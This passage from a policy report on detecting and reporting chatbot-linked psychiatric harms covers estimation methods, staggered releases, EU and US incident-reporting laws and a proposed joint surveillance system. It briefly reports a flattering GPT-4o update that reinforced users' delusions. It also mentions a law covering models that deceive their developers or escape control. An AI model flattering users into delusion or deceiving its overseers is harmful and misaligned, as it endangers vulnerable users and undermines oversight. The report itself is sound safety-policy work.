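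This problem also occurs in fields with better records than anyone has for chatbots. In Norway, according to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, when the police and labour inspectors know about a death at work, the doctor who examines the body probably hears about it and may record it as work-related. The registers then overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate of total deaths is too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources, because researchers need an additional one to assess whether the others depend on each other. Only one of the studies it reviewed, on malaria deaths, had used three. A third list of chatbot harms would help less if it drew on the same news stories as the other two.

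Other errors push the estimate up. The FTC removes names from complaints, case reports disguise patients, and reporters change names, so a researcher could easily miss that two records describe the same person. If two of the five matches in the first example went unrecognised, the estimate would rise from 400 to 667. Being on one list may also make some people less likely to appear on another, for example if a lawyer tells a client not to talk to the press.

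The existing chatbot lists are also too different to combine this way. The Danish records and the *Times* file probably have nobody in common, which would mean dividing by zero. They also use different case definitions. *Characterizing the spiral* notes that most reported cases lack a structured psychiatric assessment, so it is often unclear whether the person had a psychotic episode. If the lists covered one region, shared a definition and could be matched reliably, the estimate could still be useful as a minimum, because publicity would most likely have made it too low.

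### What carries over from medicine

Drug safety staff remove duplicate reports, write down what counts as a case, read individual reports and set an alarm threshold before they start monitoring. These practices carry over well to chatbots because they don't depend on the product being a drug. The harder methods rely on knowing who took what, how much and when, and chatbots differ from drugs in important ways on these points.

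*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* cites surveys that link heavier chatbot use to worse mental health, and it describes the risk as building up over days or weeks. Hours of use are the nearest equivalent to a drug's dose, but the link is weaker evidence of harm than it would be for a drug. A doctor usually decides a drug's dose, so if patients on a higher dose have more side effects, that is fairly good evidence that the drug is responsible. Chatbot users decide for themselves how much to use it, and heavy use may be an early symptom of mental illness.

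Drugs and vaccines have batch numbers, so investigators can trace a faulty batch. A ChatGPT user often can't tell which version answered them. OpenAI doesn't always announce changes to its models, and in an A/B test two people can get different versions on the same day. By October 2025 OpenAI was also re-routing sensitive conversations to safer models, so a user in crisis could choose one model and receive replies from another.

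Hospitals have no equivalent of a prescription record for chatbots, but the logs of the company that runs the chatbot can show when each account was in use, for how long, which version replied and the full text of the conversation. That is more detail than pharmacies have about how people take their pills. The exposure data that medicine would want therefore exists until the user or the company deletes it, but the people making diagnoses can't see it.

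Comparison groups are harder to find for chatbots than for vaccines or drugs. Investigators of RotaShield could compare vaccinated infants with unvaccinated ones, and doctors could randomly assign similar patients to rofecoxib or naproxen. Young adults who never use a chatbot may soon be too rare and unusual for researchers to compare with users. They could compare users of different chatbots, but people who download a companion app may already be lonelier than people who use a general chatbot at work.

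An engineer can send an identical conversation to two saved versions of a chatbot and compare the replies, whereas a researcher can't test two drugs separately on the same patient at the same moment. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* describes a study in which Elaine Shen and colleagues gave psychotic prompts to several versions of ChatGPT. Every version produced inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable in medicine. OpenAI's own test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations rated 27% of replies as acceptable for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and 92% for its October update. Such tests could detect a dangerous change before release, but they measure replies rather than harm to users, and nobody knows how many fewer people become deluded when the score rises from 27% to 92%.

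Medicine's methods fit some other AI products better. A self-driving car records its software version and mileage, and the date of a collision is easier to establish than the onset of a delusion. A lender has a file on every applicant, including those its algorithm approved, which gives investigators a denominator and a comparison group. Deepfake tools are a poor fit because copies circulate with no central record of their users, and no company can recall them all.

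### Staggered releases as natural experiments

Companies could create the missing comparison group by releasing new versions to different users at different times. Suppose region A gets an update on June 1 and region B gets it on July 1. During June, investigators could compare the change in admissions for psychosis in A with the change in B:

$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{June}} - A_{\text{May}}) - (B_{\text{June}} - B_{\text{May}})$$

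If admissions per million people rose from 40 to 44 in region A and from 40 to 41 in region B, the estimated effect would be three extra admissions per million. Subtracting B's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both regions equally, such as a national news story. The method fails if admissions were already following different trends in the two regions or if something else affected admissions in only one of them.

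The r/ChatGPT study comes fairly close to this design. Dai and colleagues describe their method as a simplified interrupted time series, which compares trends before and after an event. But the study had no comparison group of users who got GPT-4o later, so it could not separate the effects of the release from those of other events that spring.

Existing rollouts are too short to be much use. The April 2025 update reached everyone within two days, while delusions often take weeks to develop. A gap of a month or two between the first and last users to get an update would be more informative. Companies would also have to avoid giving new versions to paying customers first, since those customers may use the chatbot more heavily.

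Even with a longer gap, hospital admissions can reveal only large effects. Suppose each region has 10 million people and 50 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, or about 417 a month. Chance would typically shift the formula's result by about 41 cases, so investigators would need around 82 extra cases in June to be reasonably confident of an effect. That is a rise of nearly 20% in new cases, far more than anyone has suggested a single update could cause. With 100 million people in each region, they could detect a rise of about 6%.

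A company could do better by randomly assigning individual users to two groups and following both for several months. It could count flagged conversations, which are much more common than hospital admissions, and ask a sample of users about sleep, medication and hospital stays. OpenAI did part of this in April 2025, when its A/B test gave several candidate versions of GPT-4o to different users. If OpenAI kept records of who got which version and enough of the conversations, it might still be able to check whether one group showed more signs of delusion, although the test was probably too short to give a clear answer.

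This design raises an ethical problem if the company already suspects that the new version is dangerous, because the company should then withhold it from everyone. But when nobody knows which version is safer, a slow random rollout exposes fewer people to a possible fault than updating hundreds of millions of users at once.

### False alarms and late alarms

Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if the delay would do less harm than a mistake. The FDA's warning about varenicline may have kept smokers from using an effective drug for more than seven years, while rofecoxib stayed on sale for four years after a trial linked it to heart attacks.

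If a false alarm costs $F$, failing to act on a real harm costs $L$, and the probability that the harm is real is $p$, then acting is better when $pL$ is greater than $(1-p)F$. This gives a threshold of

$$p > \frac{F}{F+L}$$

If missing a harm is 20 times as bad as raising a false alarm, action is justified once the probability of harm passes about 5%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50%. Nobody has measured how bad each error is for chatbots, but the right threshold depends on the proposed action as well as the evidence.

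Asking psychiatric patients about their chatbot use takes a few minutes, so a handful of detailed cases is enough to justify it. The three complaints the FTC had by the end of April 2025 would have justified a phone call to the families and a letter to OpenAI. Removing a popular model should require stronger evidence because it can distress users, as the loss of GPT-4o did. But if a faulty version injured one in a million users each week, 800 million weekly users would mean 800 injuries for each week of delay.

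False alarms about chatbots could also end much sooner than the one about varenicline. The FDA had to wait years for the trial that showed its warning was probably mistaken. An AI company can restore an older version in about a day and compare the two versions in millions of users within months. A temporary withdrawal is therefore easier to justify for a chatbot than for most drugs, provided the company runs the comparison and lets outsiders see the result.

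## Legal duties to report, and designs for a joint system

The three people who reported delusions involving ChatGPT to the FTC in early 2025 did so voluntarily, but several laws now require AI companies to report some harms to a government. A hypothetical case can show how far those laws reach. A 26-year-old woman with no known psychiatric history talks to a general-purpose chatbot for several weeks, comes to believe that it is a god, and then spends ten days in hospital.

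### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has one reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. A company that provides such a system must report any serious incident to the national regulator of the country where it happened (European Commission, *Article 73*, text as amended to July 2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Act defines a serious incident as any incident or malfunction that leads, even indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment.

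| Type of incident | Latest time to report after the company becomes aware of it |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These are outer limits, since the company has to report as soon as it finds a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first. The regulator then has seven days to take measures. The company must also investigate, but it has to inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could hide the cause. That rule would suit chatbots, because a company can replace a model overnight and leave investigators without the original to test.

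The invented patient's case falls outside this duty because a general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. The duty also has little practical effect yet. The European Commission had expected it to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, those rules apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The postponement does not mention Article 73, but the duty can hardly bind providers of high-risk systems until the rules defining those systems apply.

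The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change and attributes it to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards.

A second duty already applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Bommasani and colleagues explain that, by default, these are models trained with at least $10^{25}$ computing operations. That almost certainly includes the models behind ChatGPT. The article quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* requires companies to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The Commission offers a voluntary code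 of practice as a way to comply, which gives companies 15 days to report serious harm to health, including mental health.

Under this second duty, the chatbot's maker would probably have to report the patient's case if it learned of her hospital stay and accepted that its model had probably contributed. Neither condition is easy to meet. Her psychiatrist has no duty to tell the company. If she wrote to the company herself, she might get only a generic reply, as Allan Brooks did. The company could also argue that she would have become ill anyway.

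Companies do not have to report milder cases, however many there are. The European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance that the Act has no duty to report mere "incidents". A company would not have to report, for example, that a thousand users lost sleep, quarrelled with their families and recovered without treatment. The closest thing to an exception is the "widespread infringement", which can involve harm to people's collective interests in at least three member states. But it requires an unlawful practice as well as harm, and the two-day reporting limit applies only to high-risk systems. The law firm Freshfields points out that the draft guidance does not cover the separate duty on makers of general-purpose models, so those makers cannot rely on it to decide borderline cases.

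European law may eventually work better for lending. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, and a discriminatory refusal can breach fundamental rights, so the supplier of a biased scoring system would have to report it from December 2027. The supplier must first discover the bias, which is difficult when each rejected applicant sees only one decision.

From December 2, 2026, the EU prohibits AI systems intended to make intimate deepfake images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. Those safeguards include correcting misuse that people observe or report, so a company that runs an image generator has good reason to set up a complaint channel.

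### California, New York and Congress

American state laws address different harms. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As enacted, the law covers catastrophic harm, injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

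One user's psychosis fits none of these categories. Ten thousand cases probably would not either, because they would be ten thousand separate incidents.

California's SB 243, also from 2025, covers companion chatbots, whose human-like replies can meet a user's social needs. From July 2027, their operators must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services and how they handle users' suicidal thoughts. The invented patient would be counted only if she had expressed such thoughts and received a referral. The count will be hard to interpret, since it rises both when more users are in danger and when the software gets better at detecting them.

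New York requires operators of AI companions to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and direct users to help, but it does not require them to report cases. The state's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires frontier developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It too is aimed at catastrophic risks and was due to take effect in January 2027.

There is no equivalent federal duty. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues noted in a 2025 conference paper, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, that Congress had not yet passed a bill with adverse event reporting for AI. The frontier-AI bills before Congress in December 2026 are still proposals. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended building the capacity to respond to AI incidents, but its main new institution would share information about security threats.

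| Law | In force in December 2026? | Would anyone have to report the patient? | Would many mild cases count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty for high-risk systems | In practice, not before December 2027 | No | Only as a widespread infringement |
| EU duty for general-purpose models | Yes | Probably, if the company knows and accepts a link | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | No |
| California SB 243 | Yes, but reports start in July 2027 | No, though a crisis referral would enter a yearly total | Only as crisis referrals |
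| New York's companion law | Yes | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No | No |
| Federal bills | No | No | No |

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that high legal thresholds for reporting, such as those in the EU AI Act and SB 53, make official-looking incident totals severe underestimates. They cite Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Legal thresholds can't have affected those numbers much, because the Index takes them from a database built mostly on news reports. But the argument will apply to the reports that regulators receive under the new laws. A regulator who sees no reports of psychosis won't be able to tell whether the harm is absent or falls below the threshold.

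### Checking 480 past incidents

Laws also depend on companies noticing their own failures. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to find out how often companies do. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes. They then used software to search the news reports and other data on each incident for signs that somebody had done what nine provisions call for. The provisions come from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risks.

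In 77.1% of the incidents, the software found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after a product goes on sale. Among incidents serious enough for the Act's reporting duty, 82.9% showed no sign of a report. Companies were better at reacting, and in 57.5% of the incidents the system was recalled, suspended or removed, usually after outsiders had complained.

These figures do not show that companies broke the law. The EU's duties for high-risk systems were not yet in force when most of the incidents happened, and the American framework is voluntary. Reporters covering a faulty algorithm also have little reason to mention the company's monitoring procedures, so the lack of press coverage is weak evidence that there were none. Mumtaz and colleagues used a separate category for insufficient evidence, but the monitoring result still largely treats a lack of public evidence as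 non-compliance.

Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Of those 24, 21 (87.5%) at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with about 24 of the other 456 (5.3%). Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that internal monitoring may improve compliance, although they warn that well-run companies may be better at both monitoring and compliance. A more basic problem is that the software's test for monitoring depended partly on how an incident was detected, so an incident that a company found itself was likely to pass almost by definition.

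The 5% share of internal discoveries is easier to interpret, but it probably understates the share of all AI failures that companies discover themselves, because faults they find and fix quietly never appear in the database. It does fit the chatbot case, in which OpenAI learned of both the faulty GPT-4o update and the delusions from users. A reporting duty that applied only to companies would have depended on OpenAI, which learned of these problems after its users did.

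### Two proposals for adverse event reporting

In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues propose combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and Gailmard and colleagues propose the same. Gailmard and two co-authors, Spence and Daniel Ho, also worked on the California report, so the agreement between the two is not independent support for this design.

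Both proposals begin with a short list of severe events that developers must report. The agency in charge would review the list regularly, extend it when voluntary reports revealed something new, and pass reports to whichever regulator already had the power to act. Gailmard and colleagues base their recommendations on 21 studies of existing reporting systems and a comparison of 11 systems, covering medicine, transport and digital security. One precedent is a federal rule that required companies developing automated driving systems to report crashes within a day.

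Bommasani and colleagues say that an advantage of adverse event reporting is that regulators need not name every harm in advance. The short list of harms that companies must report loses this advantage. Few people drawing up such a list in 2024 would have included delusions, so reports of them would have had to come voluntarily from families and doctors. The quality of the form for those reports therefore matters at least as much as the duty on companies.

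Bommasani and colleagues also suggest excusing developers from some mandatory reports if they test a product thoroughly before release and publish a summary. The GPT-4o update, which did well in most of OpenAI's tests, is a good argument against this, because an exemption would remove the duty to report the failures that testing misses.

Cost is one objection to both proposals. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies pay only when something goes wrong and that the government can reuse existing systems. They cite an estimate that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, will need billions of dollars over ten years to run its mandatory reporting scheme, but argue that cyberattacks probably cost far more. CISA's scheme covers sixteen sectors, including energy, transport and finance, so one for chatbots should be much cheaper. Even a small scheme might be too expensive for the agencies that now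 deal with AI. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million in 2024.

A more serious danger is that regulators would receive too many poor reports. If OpenAI had to make weekly reports of every user who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, its own estimate implies about 29 million reports a year, nearly five times as many as the FDA receives for all the products it regulates. Many would be false alarms. The proposed remedy, defining narrowly what must be reported, works for individual cases. For automated flags, a regulator would do better to ask for totals and error rates.

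Companies may also fear that their reports will be used against them in court. Gailmard and colleagues suggest a safe harbour that would protect companies from punishment if they reported promptly and openly and had not been wilfully negligent. They point to NASA's confidential aviation reporting system, under which pilots who report a mistake receive some immunity from penalties. However, a pilot who reports a near miss does not usually risk a lawsuit from a bereaved family, as an AI company might. A narrower rule could stop lawyers from using the report itself as evidence while leaving families free to sue over the harm. The EU's approach is even more modest. According to act legal, the Commission only clarifies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

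Privacy is also a concern, because a useful report may contain a psychiatric diagnosis and extracts from intimate conversations. Both proposals rely on confidential reports and anonymised summaries. Neither completely solves the problem Østergaard's team faced in Denmark, where a category with fewer than five patients was too small to publish. However, a regulator could read such cases in private and act on them without publishing details.

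Under-reporting is hard to fix. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that many people ignore even mandatory reporting requirements, and that reporting works best for risks that both companies and regulators want to reduce. Chatbot-linked psychosis only partly fits that description. AI companies do not want their users in hospital, but the flattering version of GPT-4o was popular.

### A joint design

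Nobody has built a system that combines these sources, but other fields or proposals already offer each of the parts.

The first part is a shared case definition. It could combine the CDC's levels of certainty with the Vanderbilt team's rule that delusions about AI are not enough on their own. A confirmed case could require a clinician's diagnosis and dated chats in which the chatbot supported the delusion. A probable case would require the diagnosis and an account from the patient or family. A suspected case would rest on timing alone. Hospitals, support groups and lawyers could then use the same labels, which would make their lists of cases comparable.

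The second part is a routine question about AI use, as Julia Sheffield of the Vanderbilt team recommends. Only selected clinics would need to ask it, much as health agencies track influenza through a limited number of doctors' practices that report in the same way every week. Because the clinics would ask every patient, news stories would affect their counts much less than they affect voluntary reports. The clinics would also record patients who use chatbots without trouble, which no other medical source does reliably.

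The number of clinics depends on how rare the harm is. If a share $p$ of patients are cases, the chance that $n$ patients include at least one is $1-(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 95% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If the rate were 1 in 10,000, somewhat below the rates in the Danish and Vanderbilt notes, clinics would have to put the question to about 30,000 patients. A hundred psychiatrists who each see 300 new patients a year could do that in a year, and 400 could do it in three months. At two minutes per patient, the 400 psychiatrists would spend a total of about 4,000 hours a year on the question, or roughly two full-time jobs.

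One case is seldom a signal, and for a 95% chance of finding at least three, the clinics would need to ask roughly 63,000 patients. If half of those affected concealed their chatbot use, the clinics would need to ask twice as many patients, whether to find one case or three. But a direct question should uncover cases that are now missing from the notes. If the true rate were ten times higher, 3,000 patients would be enough for the same chance of finding at least one case, and 6,300 for at least three.

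The third part is the model version, which every report should include, just as vaccine reports include a batch number. Users often do not know the version, so the form could record the account and the dates of use. With the patient's consent, the company could then look up the version in its logs.

Fourth, companies would have to publish denominators. Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of such base rates among the unsolved problems of adverse event reporting, and Steven Adler has called for regular figures on mental health risks. The most useful denominators would be the number of users and hours of use for each version, by country and age group. Suppose that 20 million people use an old version and 10 million use a new one, and that the clinics and the public report 12 cases on the old version and 18 on the new. The rates are then 0.6 and 1.8 cases per million users. If the versions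 were equally risky, the new one would have 18 or more of the 30 cases only about once in 400 times. Publicity would affect both versions at once, so it would distort this comparison less than it would distort a comparison between months. For the comparison to be fair, users would have to receive the new version at random, or at least not because they were heavier users.

The fifth part is an alert threshold that the administrators set before they see the data, as analysts at the Vaccine Safety Datalink do. A network that asks everyone the same question could establish a baseline in its first year, unlike a hospital that only searches its notes. The network would have to adjust the baseline as more patients used chatbots, and it could measure how fast use was growing from the answers.

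Such a network would be quick to detect large changes and slow to detect small ones. Suppose it asks 30,000 patients every three months and normally finds three cases. If the rate doubles, the number of cases $n$ will on average be twice the expected number $\mu$, and the log-likelihood ratio that vaccine analysts use becomes

$$\text{LLR} = (\mu - 2\mu) + 2\mu\ln 2 \approx 0.386\,\mu$$

With a threshold of 3.5, the alert would typically come after nine months, when $\mu$ reaches about nine. By then the company might have replaced the model. If the rate rose fivefold, the alert would typically come in about four weeks. The clinics could therefore catch another harm on the scale of RotaShield, but smaller increases would have to be detected in the companies' own data. The administrators should also decide in advance how to respond to each level of alert, which is the purpose of the six phases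 that Abraham and colleagues borrowed from epidemic management.

The sixth part is independent access to company data, for example through the secure repositories that Jared Moore and colleagues proposed. Gailmard and colleagues describe two partnerships that could serve as models. After the Morris worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, a US defence research agency and Carnegie Mellon University set up a centre to coordinate the response to security flaws. A group of academics called RADAR has investigated suspected drug reactions since 1998 and found some sooner than the FDA did. A similar group for chatbots could run the same classifier on conversations with a chatbot's old and new versions. It could then read a sample of both flagged and unflagged chats to measure the classifier's errors.

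The last part is a follow-up study that starts automatically after an alert. The medical models are Kaiser's record search on RotaShield and the EAGLES trial of varenicline. For a chatbot, investigators could interview patients in the network about their sleep, drug use and earlier symptoms. They could also compare users whom the company had assigned at random to different versions. The company would have to preserve those versions and a record of who used each one. This requirement could build on the EU's rule against altering a system before telling the authorities. The company should still be able to switch users to a safer version immediately, as long as it keeps a copy of the one it withdrew.

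A joint system would also need someone with the authority to run it. In Dai and colleagues' proposal for aggregated individual reporting, an administrator commits in advance to act on certain patterns. Gailmard and colleagues would send reports of AI failures to existing agencies, such as the FDA for faults in medical devices. But a general-purpose chatbot is not normally sold as a medical device, the FTC deals mainly with unfair business practices, and California's emergency office deals with catastrophes. Unless a legislature gives one of these agencies the job, none will be responsible for looking for further cases when a psychiatrist finds the third in her clinic.
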